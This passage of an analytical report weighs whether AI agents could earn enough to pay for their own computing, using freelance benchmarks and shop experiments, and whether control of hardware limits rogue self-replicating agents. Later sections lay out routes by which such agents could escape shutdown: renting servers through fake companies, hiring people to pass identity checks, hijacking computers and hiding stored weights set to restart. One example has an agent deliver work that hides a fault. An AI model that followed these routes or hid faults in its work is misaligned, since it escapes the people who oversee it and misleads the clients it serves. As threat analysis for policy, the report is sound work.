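Every term covers the same period, such as a week or a month. Inference is the cost of tokens or GPU time. Tools are the paid software and outside APIs the agent uses, and hosting is the servers and storage for everything else. The transaction fees in the formula are for cryptocurrency payments, but a freelance platform's commission would belong there too. Retries are the cost of work the agent has to repeat or throw away.

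An agent can meet this condition on average and still run out of money. It has to pay its bills whether or not it finds work, so it needs savings to get through a bad month. It may also have to share its income. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the agent sends its developer part of its surplus whenever its balance passes a set level.

Qu and colleagues point out that few tests measure an agent's income and costs together. Most measure only whether the agent's work is good enough to sell.

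### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the kind of work that clients buy from freelancers. Its 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and most came from people who work through the platform Upwork. For each project, the agent receives the brief and accompanying files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work.

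Scores have risen quickly. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Model or agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, a commercial agent | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
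| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the increase. By July, agents also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

The freelancers charged an average of $632.60 per project, but half of the projects cost $200 or less. The average project took 28.9 hours, so they earned about $22 an hour. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the projects' total value of $143,991. That is 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. If Fable 5.2 had the same ratio of earnings to projects, the 41.3% of projects it succeeded on would bring in about a fifth of the money.

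Computing costs could use up much of that income. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, though most projects used less. An agent that spent the full $150 every time and passed 15.8% of projects would pay $949 per success, more than the average project was worth. At Fable 5.2's pass rate, the same spending would come to $363 per success.

An agent would do better to learn which kinds of work it is good at and refuse the rest than to choose short jobs. Models did not succeed less often on RLI jobs that take people longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the models still can't do it, while they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

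Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, listed no open-weight models in July. GPT-5.5 came out about seven months before Fable 5.2, and Fable 5 came out about five months before Fable 5.2. If open models also trail by four to seven months on this test, the best of them would pass roughly 6% to 16% of projects.

### Coding and office work

Open models do much better on some other kinds of work. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains free software for building websites, published results for 21 coding tasks that each model tried three times. Kimi K3 solved 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 92%. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a gaming card when quantized, solved 76%. Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.30 per success, but nobody was offering money for these tasks.

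In early 2025, OpenAI tested models on about 1,500 coding tasks that had earned freelancers a total of $1 million. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000. Models are much better now, but those prices date from a time when clients had to hire people for this work.

Results for office work depend heavily on how strictly it is marked. In a test of 122 professional tasks by the data company Snorkel AI, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 43.4%, level with Claude Opus 5.5 and just behind the leader at 45.9%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work and requires an answer to meet 95% of the marking criteria. The best closed model passed 10.8% of attempts, the best open one 1.6%, and K3 none. A client who needs a correct tax return will probably apply a standard closer to that of *DAYJOB*.

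### Simulated businesses

In Vending-Bench 2, the year-long vending machine simulation, agents also have to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model on Epoch AI's earlier list ended the year with $16,843, about a quarter of that, including $500 in starting money. Its profit for the year would pay for about one month of an eight-GPU server at $23 an hour.

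In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) charged agents for their own computing. Each of six agents started with 38 units of "energy" and paid 3 units a day to stay in the game, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. Each day there were three computer security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent was eliminated when its balance reached zero.

Over 12 runs of the game, the agents earned 944 units. Their model calls cost about 1,470 and the daily charges about 2,370, so they earned a quarter of what they needed and paid for most of this from their starting balances. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. The puzzles paid up to 70 units a day, more than the 29 or so that six agents needed. But Zhang and Shang chose the prices to study how agents trade and govern themselves, so the shortfall doesn't predict what would happen in a real market.

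### Real businesses

Agents that run real shops have mostly lost money. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and the first phase failed financially. Anthropic then gave it a second agent as a manager and the ability to collect payment before ordering goods. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running a similar vending machine to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

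Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, in Accounting Today, reported that the shop had lost about $13,000 and needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent makes up about half of that, so cheaper tokens wouldn't make the shop profitable. It was still losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot.

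Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Willison (2026) relays some of Mona's purchases, including 120 eggs, although the café has no stove.

Online businesses avoid the rent, but they still need customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses it lists, including a translation service and one that prints funeral programmes, had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142, and none had made a profit.

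Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents per post. They don't give its costs. A 1,000-word post is about 1,300 tokens, which would cost five cents to write at Fable 5.2's current price and two cents at K3's, plus the cost of anything the model read, so the agent may have made a small profit. At that rate, it would have earned about $870 a month, enough to rent a gaming card but only about a twentieth of the cost of a $23-an-hour server.

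These cases are few, and several are demonstrations the company ran to see what would go wrong. An agent that made money would also have little reason to advertise it. Still, the losses came mainly from too few customers and poor business decisions, which tests of finished work don't measure.

### Why a pass rate is not an income

An agent in the RLI is given its projects and doesn't have to find them. The freelancers who supplied the projects had, on average, completed 89 earlier jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364, about $10 for each hour worked. Their records and ratings help new clients decide whether to trust them. A new seller has no record and may first have to charge low prices to build one.

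The test also leaves out work that involves teamwork or talking to clients, such as tutoring. Real clients change their minds and ask for revisions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI and two similar tests and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

Failures have consequences in a market that they don't have in a test. At a 41.3% pass rate, almost six in ten clients would get work they could reasonably reject. Some would demand refunds or leave bad reviews, and the platform might close the account. The agent might also hide a fault. When GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom, it delivered a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. A client might pay for such work and dispute the bill later.

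Some features of the RLI make agents look worse than they would in a real market. The RLI excludes programming work with no visible result because evaluators couldn't easily judge it, yet programming is among the things agents do best. Clients might also accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

### Monthly balances for three set-ups

A simple balance shows how much work different agents would need. It rests on these assumptions:

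- Each accepted job pays $200, the median price in the RLI. Commission and payment fees take 10%, which leaves $180.
- Clients pay nothing for work they reject.
- Tools, storage and a small server for the agent's software cost $100 a month.
- The agent can work all 730 hours of the month and never runs out of clients.

The first agent runs a small model on an RTX 5090 rented at the lowest price offered, 13.8 cents an hour or about $100 a month. No model that runs on a gaming card has a published RLI score, so the comparison of earnings and costs uses 2.5%, the record score from October 2025.

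The second agent runs a large open model on an eight-GPU server at about $23 an hour, or $16,600 a month. Eight H100s cost about that much in actual deals and can hold Hy4 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Owning a B300 server, which can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, also costs about that much, but renting one at the late-November market price costs about $63,000 a month. The balance is based on a 10% pass rate for all these models.

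The third agent spends $50 per attempt on tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which passes 41.3% of projects. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. $50 buys about 69 million tokens in the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded.

| Set-up | Fixed costs per month | Computing cost per attempt | Paid jobs needed | Attempts needed |
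|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on a gaming card | $200 | In the rent | 2 | 80 |
| Large open model on a server at $23 an hour | $16,700 | In the rent | 93 | 930 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a B300 server at the market price | $63,500 | In the rent | 353 | 3,530 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 through an API | $100 | $50 | 2 | 5 |

The agent running on a gaming card needs only two paid jobs a month and has about nine hours for each attempt. But to get those two, it would have to find 80 clients and fail 78 of them. If it took only coding tasks like the ones Qwen3.8-27B solved 76% of the time, three attempts would be enough.

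The agent on the $23-an-hour server would need 93 paid jobs a month, more than the average freelancer in the RLI had completed in their whole time on Upwork. The server could probably handle this workload, because running eight sessions at once would allow about six hours for each attempt. If each job paid the average project price of $632.60, the agent would need 30 a month.

The API agent has almost no fixed costs, so it can wait for work. Its main risk is spending too much on each attempt. An attempt with a 41.3% chance of earning $180 brings in $74 on average, so if each attempt costs more than that, the agent loses money however many clients it has. An agent could also avoid server rent by buying an open model's tokens through an API, but it would again depend on a provider.

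This comparison does not apply to an agent that makes money through crime or uses stolen computing, because market prices no longer limit its income or its costs. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account with an AI developer in March 2026 and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. That amount would have paid for about nine months' rental of the B300 server. The attackers lost access once METR noticed.

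### Could an agent earn $2 million to $3 million a year?

The early-2026 analysis of agents' costs was far more optimistic. It estimated that an agent with an AI checker could earn $2 million to $3 million a year. The agent would have a 40-hour time horizon, meaning that it succeeds at half of the jobs that take a person 40 hours, and would sell such jobs for $6,000 each. The checker would catch 45% of the failures, so 64% of delivered jobs would be good. Each delivered job would cost about $1,000 in computing. With nine regular clients, the agent would make $237,000 a month in profit, which implies about 60 jobs a month.

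The result depends heavily on the price, which the analysis bases on a rate of $150 an hour for a person. Freelancers in the RLI earned $22 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour job would pay about $880, less than the computing would cost.

However, computing may be cheaper than the analysis assumed. If each attempt cost 3% of the $6,000 price, the share reported for successful runs in the reply to Ord, a delivered job would cost about $260. At freelance prices, 60 jobs a month would then bring in about $220,000 a year, even if clients paid only for good work. That is about a tenth of the original estimate but would still cover the $23-an-hour server if the agent needed one.

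Finding 60 jobs a month may be harder than doing them. The profit figures imply that clients would pay for about half of the bad work and reject the rest, so about 18% of deliveries would be rejected. Each client would order nearly seven jobs a month, so roughly three-quarters of clients would reject at least one job in a given month. The analysis assumed that 30% of those clients would leave, so the agent would have to replace about two of its nine clients a month. These rates are assumptions. The eight businesses from Andon Labs had only 11 sales between them.

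The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and tuned it on older models. The judge accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work, while human evaluators accepted only 8.3%, so at least half of the work it accepted was bad. But it still rejected at least 80% of the bad work, compared with the 45% that the estimate assumed for the checker. If it rejected 80% of the bad work and accepted all the good work from an agent that succeeded half the time, about 83% of deliveries would be good.

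A checker on a real job would probably do worse. The AI judge could compare each result with a professional's finished version of the same work, which a checker on a real job wouldn't have. The judge also accepted a larger share of bad work from newer models than from the ones used to tune it.

The agent would also have to get started, which the analysis treated as a 160-hour plan that includes setting up a website, payments and a way to find clients. With a 40-hour horizon, the agent would have a 16% chance of success per attempt and an 83% chance within ten attempts. The table uses the same formula for current horizons.

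| Time horizon | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours (low estimate for open models) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 12 hours (high estimate for open models) | 1.4% | 13% |
| 27 hours (best public models) | 9% | 61% |
| 40 hours (the analysis) | 16% | 83% |

The figures for ten attempts are too high if the agent keeps failing for the same reason. Each attempt would also cost about $2,800 at the analysis's prices, so somebody would have to provide up to $28,000 before the first sale. On the other hand, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach a 40-hour horizon in early 2027, rather than in November 2027 as the analysis projected.

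Make Me a Million-Bench suggests that the analysis was wrong about which part of running a business is hardest for agents. Agents in the benchmark already have websites, products and a few sales, so opening a business may be easier than a 160-hour plan implies. Getting enough customers to make a profit appears to be much harder.

### If anyone can run the same model

Even an agent that does good work may not be able to keep charging what a human would. At $50 per attempt and a 41.3% pass rate, each success costs the API agent $121. If it charges $200, another agent using the same model can charge $180, and competition would push the price towards $121 plus fees. Clients could also skip the agent and give the job to the model themselves.

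Mazeika and colleagues measure this fall in prices as "autoflation". For each RLI project, they take the lower of the freelancer's price and the lowest cost at which any tested AI completed the work. They add up these amounts and calculate how far the total is below what the freelancers charged. The saving was close to zero in October 2025. As it grows, a client who knows the cheapest method has less reason to pay anyone the old price.

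Competition is hardest on agents that run large models on their own servers, because tokens from a big provider can cost less than tokens from a rented server handling only a few sessions. If agents that buy the cheaper tokens set the price of a job, an agent paying for a half-empty server will lose money.

An agent can survive by just covering its costs, whereas a human freelancer also has to buy food and a company has to pay its owners. But an agent with no surplus can't save for a bad month or pay for copies of itself. It also has to be about as efficient as its competitors, because at a price that just covers their costs, a less efficient agent would lose money.

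Two agents with the same model may still offer different services. One may have better tools, more knowledge of a client's business or a long record of good work. Many clients also don't know how to use an agent and would rather pay somebody else to do it. These advantages can keep prices above cost for a while, but they take time to build, and a good reputation is worth little if the platform closes the agent's account.

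An agent could also keep moving to new kinds of work before prices fall. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that monitors its profits, tests changes to its methods and reverses those that don't work. But they say agents can't yet do this reliably, because a change that helps with one task may make the agent worse at others.

Lower prices may bring in more customers, since a small business that won't pay $200 for a logo might pay $20. An agent with low fixed costs could cover its expenses with such work. At $20 a job, the agent on a gaming card would need 12 paid jobs a month to break even, while the agent on the $23-an-hour server would need 930.

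## How far control over computing hardware still limits an agent

The chokepoint argument works only if all four of its premises are true, which depends largely on the size of the model. A model that fits on a gaming card runs on hardware that millions of people own, where nobody is likely to notice it. The best open model needs a server, and most servers of that kind belong to cloud and technology companies. With either model, keeping a few copies running is much easier than multiplying to large numbers.

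### How many machines could host each size of model

Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards each year, but most have less than the roughly 24 GB that a 27- to 35-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. As a rough guess, people own a few million cards with that much memory. Heavier quantization increases the number of usable cards. Kim's 10 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B fits on a 16 GB card, and there are probably more than ten million of those.

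The figures for data-centre GPUs are firmer. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia's revenue that it had shipped 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs.

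Four million Hopper GPUs would make 500,000 servers of eight GPUs each. Most Blackwell GPUs sit in racks of 72 instead. Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million had been sold by the end of 2025, enough for about 48,000 racks, and an operator can divide a rack among several copies of a model. The table shows how many copies this hardware could hold if it ran nothing else.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Copies the hardware could hold | Main owners |
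|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B | One gaming card with 24 GB or more | A few million (rough guess) | Individuals and small firms |
| Hy4 | Eight H100s or four B200s | About 1.3 million | Cloud and technology companies |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s, 16 B200s or H200s, or 24 H100s | About 500,000 | Cloud and technology companies |

The last two figures leave out AMD's GPUs, the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, large desktops such as the Mac Studio, and everything sold in 2026. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so there is probably now enough capacity for more than a million copies of K3.1 Pro.

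Large servers are therefore too common to be called scarce, but they are hard for an agent to get because other people own them and already have uses for them. A gaming card often sits idle for most of the day, while a company that spends a million dollars on a server tries to keep it busy.

### Who owns the large machines

Ownership of the world's AI computing capacity has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by then at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The remaining 29% would equal about 5.8 million H100s, or 725,000 servers with eight each.

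The 71% figure includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, so the market for ordinary Nvidia GPUs is less concentrated than that. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue from 2024 to early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates. But a new customer can't rent all the GPUs sold to other buyers, because large companies already rent some of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers, and that Meta rents from the smaller cloud company CoreWeave.

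Location also matters, because a government can give orders to companies on its territory. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US government's authority probably extends to more than 72%, since American companies also own data centres abroad.

Control is tightest over chip manufacturing. Epoch AI notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. If a government used this to stop sales to unapproved buyers, it would affect only future supply. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs probably last three to six years, so those already sold would remain usable for some time. Buyers also get around sales restrictions through smugglers, who have brought export-controlled chips into China. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude these chips.

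### The debate over autonomous replication

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asked whether an AI could earn a dollar per GPU-hour. The essay set off a long argument about these limits. Segerie called for a nonproliferation treaty to prevent AI systems that copy themselves, earn enough to cover their running costs and adapt to avoid shutdown. Segerie expected early versions to be crude enough to stop, but thought a later one might be impossible to eradicate, because even if every cloud company restarted its machines, somebody could download the model and launch it again.

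One critic replied that such an AI would have to live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people trying to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models with far less computing. The critic was more worried about models that companies deploy on purpose and trust with sensitive work. Another participant answered that a large group of rogue agents would have an enormous supply of skilled labour. The critic thought a larger group would be easier to detect. The critic added that agents might get away with profitable crimes, but the authorities could fairly easily stop them from paying for computing.

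The other participants doubted that last point. To stop such payments, governments would have to police everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s, and one person reported renting three of them the week before without any identity check. Another said agents could get around stricter rules by recruiting people to buy GPUs in shops, setting up fake start-ups to order them, or putting machines in ordinary office buildings. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different security, the police might never find them all. But this participant didn't expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, or to compete with well-funded companies.

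The two camps disagreed about whether anyone could eliminate rogue agents, but they largely agreed that such agents would have far less computing power than legitimate users. The evidence on hardware and prices is now relevant to several of their claims.

The claim that payment is easy to stop is strongest for large clouds and for APIs run by a single company. It is much weaker for small hosts, because dozens of companies rent out H100s and the small ones usually charge less than the large clouds. But these prices don't show how many small hosts check their customers' identities, and one person's experience in 2024 is weak evidence about today's market.

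The claim that eight-GPU servers are hard to police looks stronger now than it did during the debate, because hundreds of thousands exist and capable models need fewer of them. One participant guessed that a rogue AI's weights would take up 5 TB at 4 bits and need eight to 12 servers. The best open model takes up 1.56 TB and runs on one B300 server. Many useful models now fit on a gaming card, which a rule about eight-GPU servers wouldn't affect.

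A stolen closed model might still be as large as the participants assumed. One of them considered running a 10 TB model on 20 rented servers joined by an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 GB per second. If the model were split by layer, each server would send the next about 32 KB per token, so the connection could carry about 30,000 tokens per second. The participant judged this setup borderline but probably workable, though it would keep the GPUs only 20% to 25% busy and require many simultaneous requests.

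There is very strong evidence that legitimate users would outmatch rogue agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. A rogue group with 125 B300 servers would have 1,000 GPUs. Even if each GPU was equivalent to three H100s, the group would have less than 0.2% of OpenAI's capacity.

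Another participant argued that competition would limit ownerless agents even if nobody policed them. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, a company can run the same kind of agent for profit, and it will keep adding copies until competition lowers the price of the work or raises the price of GPUs. That would leave little profit for ownerless agents. GPU rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names growing demand from Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. This fits the argument, but those companies were buying computing for their whole business, not only for agents that do paid work.

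### Surviving and growing

A single copy needs so little of the world's hardware that no realistic restriction on total supply would affect it. Running a million copies would require one of the largest computing operations in the world. The table assumes that eight copies share a B300 server, about the limit in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, and that each copy of a small model runs on its own gaming card. The B300 rent is from late November, and the RTX 5090 rent is the lowest offer in September.

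| Copies | B300 servers for K3.1 Pro | Share of end-2025 capacity | Monthly rent for the servers | Monthly rent for gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | $63,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.025% | $7.9 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 25% | $7.9 billion | $100 million |

In the third column, capacity means the half a million copies of K3.1 Pro that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs could hold. If that capacity has since grown 2.6-fold, a million agents would need about 10% of it.

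A thousand copies of an agent would be limited more by money than by hardware. Their servers would draw about 1.75 MW, which a few dozen hosts could supply without any of them noticing an unusual customer. But at $200 a job, less 10% for commission and payment fees, the group would need roughly 44,000 paid jobs a month to cover the servers' rent, and agents that run businesses have so far struggled to find any customers.

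A million copies of K3.1 Pro couldn't stay hidden. Renting servers for them would cost $95 billion a year, nearly twice the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The servers would draw 1.75 GW before cooling, almost as much as the 1.9 GW capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. It would also be impossible to rent that many servers without using the largest cloud companies.

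Small models make growth much cheaper, but rents would rise above those in the table long before the agents had a million cards. That would be a large share of all cards with 24 GB or more, and few owners offer theirs for rent. To go further, the agents would have to buy cards or break into other people's computers. Hijacking gaming computers is the cheapest way to get large numbers of cards, and the one cloud companies can do least to stop. The agents would still have only a small model's abilities, which matters if they face defenders with more capable models.

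### When new copies outpace shutdowns

Qu and colleagues express the condition for a group of agents to persist as:

*λ_spawn > λ_takedown*

The left side is the rate at which the group gets new copies working, and the right side is the rate at which it loses old ones. If the condition holds, no single shutdown ends the group, because it can replace any host it loses.

The condition describes an average, and a small group can die out even when it holds. Suppose each copy starts a new one every two months on average and lasts two and a half months. The expected number of copies then grows by about 10% a month. If copies succeed and fail independently, the standard formula for populations of this kind is:

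*chance of dying out = (rate of loss ÷ rate of new copies)^(number of copies at the start)*

If each copy of an agent makes new copies at a rate of 0.5 per month and is lost at a rate of 0.4 per month, a group that starts with one copy has an 80% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may disappear before they multiply. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to about 11%.

Copies of an agent rarely fail independently. They may share a model, a payment service or a security flaw, so that one discovery exposes them all. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which each copy has its own cryptocurrency wallet, and another in which all copies share a wallet that the developer set up. In the second, the developer can stop the group from growing by withdrawing the funds. If a hundred copies depend on one wallet, their chance of survival may be closer to that of a single copy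 than to that of a hundred independent ones.

The condition also leaves out the cost of a new copy. Suppose an agent on a rented gaming card earns $20 a month more than it spends, and needs $200 to set up another copy. It can start one copy every ten months, so the group grows only if the average copy lasts longer than that. Hosts and police could keep such a group from growing even if they took months to shut down each copy. An agent that uses stolen computing power, or has a human sponsor, doesn't face this limit.

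Neither rate is likely to stay constant as the group grows. More copies compete for the same jobs, which leaves less money for new copies, and more activity attracts more investigators. Growth would then stop at the size where gains and losses balance. Segerie expected such a plateau and compared it to an endemic virus, which keeps circulating without infecting everybody. The plateau could be at ten copies or ten million, depending on how much the agents earn and how hard people look for them, and nobody has measured either.

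The group might survive the loss of every running copy. An agent could leave its weights and instructions on a rented disk or a hijacked computer, with a small program set to restart it months later. Investigators would have to find the stored copies as well as the active ones.

An agent's survival is also weak evidence that it will do harm. A few agents that earn just enough to rent their hardware might only do freelance work. Qu and colleagues argue that rare agents could still matter a great deal, and compare them to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked marginal at first. But botnets did damage by running on huge numbers of machines, so they are better evidence that growth is dangerous than that a few surviving agents are.

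### Agents that buy their thinking

An agent that buys tokens through an API doesn't need its own copy of the model. Its instructions, passwords, software and record of past work may take up only a few megabytes, so it can copy itself in seconds to the cheapest rented server or an old laptop.

Such an agent also benefits from a large provider's efficiency. Epoch AI's supply estimate assumed that each user receives 35 tokens per second and that Nvidia's newest chips all run Kimi K2.6. At that speed, a million agents would write 35 million tokens per second. This would take about 0.6% of the chips' capacity if the agents read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, and 7% if they read 128,000. K3 uses about three times as many active parameters as K2.6, so running the agents on K3 would probably take a larger share. Agents that ran K3.1 Pro on their own rented servers would need far more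 hardware than a large provider to run the same number of copies.

In exchange, the agent depends completely on whoever sells it tokens. The provider handles every word the model reads and writes, so it has much better evidence of what the agent is doing than a company that only rents out GPUs.

A provider still has to notice the agent among its other customers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. A thousand agents that wrote constantly and read 25 tokens for each one they wrote would account for about 0.02% of this, too little to stand out by volume, while a million would account for almost 20%. The thieves who used METR's stolen API key kept their access for three weeks, which suggests that even unauthorised use can go unnoticed for weeks.

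A refusal matters more if the agent runs on a closed model. Only the developer and its cloud partners sell access to a closed model, so they can cut the agent off from it completely. An agent using an open model can move its instructions and memory to another provider and behave much the same. Qu and colleagues note that some services accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. But these companies can also refuse a customer, and some of the providers behind them may check what their models are doing.

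In an online discussion in early 2026, one participant expected the first self-copying agents to use a company's model instead of running their own weights, and to do limited harm. Open models were then too weak at long tasks, so the agents would need one of the few companies with good enough models, and those companies could stop them. The participant thought that agents able to run their own weights would be much harder to shut down once open models improved. Open models, including K3 and K3.1 Pro, have improved a great deal since then, so these companies now have less control over agents. They still have strong control over agents doing jobs that only the best closed models can do.

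An agent could also combine the two methods. It could buy tokens from the best provider while it has an account, and keep a small open model on a gaming card as a reserve. If the provider closed the account, the small model would only need to be good enough to open another account, which takes much less capability than doing all the agent's work.

### Which rules reach a rented GPU

Most existing rules about AI computing apply to selling chips or training models, so they don't cover an agent that rents a server to run a finished model.

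| Measure | Status | Does it reach a finished model on rented GPUs? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | In force | Partly, through checks on certain customers |
| Computing threshold in the EU's AI Act | In force | No, it counts only the computing used for training |
| US reporting thresholds of 2023 | Revoked | Only for clusters far larger than an agent needs |
| US identity checks on foreign cloud customers | 2024 proposal | Yes |
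| Location checks on exported chips | 2025 bill in the US Congress | It would show where a chip is, but not what it runs |
| Chips that need a valid authorisation | 2024 think-tank proposal | Yes, on new chips |
| Monitoring of automated rentals | Proposal from Qu and colleagues | Yes |

US export controls restrict buying advanced chips more than renting them. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but according to Epoch AI, US rules generally allow them to use such chips in data centres outside China, except for customers on sanctions lists and certain prohibited uses. These restrictions apply whether the customer trains a model or runs one. They would rarely catch an agent that rents through an invented company, because the company wouldn't be on any list.

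The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on a host that rents out GPUs to run it. The 2023 US executive order set a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Going by Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's racks, a server with eight B300 GPUs can do at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so an agent would need more than 800 such servers in one data centre to reach the cluster threshold.

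The 2024 US proposal on cloud customers would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who only wanted to run a model. A separate duty to report what customers were doing applied only when they trained a large model, and the 2023 order behind that duty is no longer in force. The identity checks would not have covered American customers or hosts in other countries.

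An agent might also get past an identity check with human help. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. Someone hired there could open an account under their own name, perhaps without knowing what it was for. The host could then give investigators a real person to question, but the agent would already be running.

Qu and colleagues suggest that cloud companies look at behaviour as well as identity by watching for unusual patterns of automated rental, and that services add costs or human checks for entirely automated customers. But ordinary companies also use software to rent and release servers all day, so an agent that grows slowly may look like any small business. Qu and colleagues also propose that people remain liable if they materially help to deploy such an agent or benefit from it, especially where required safeguards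 are missing. This could give small hosts a reason to ask more questions.

All these measures depend on a company that sells, rents or ships the hardware, so they can't affect a gaming card that somebody already owns or a model running on it.
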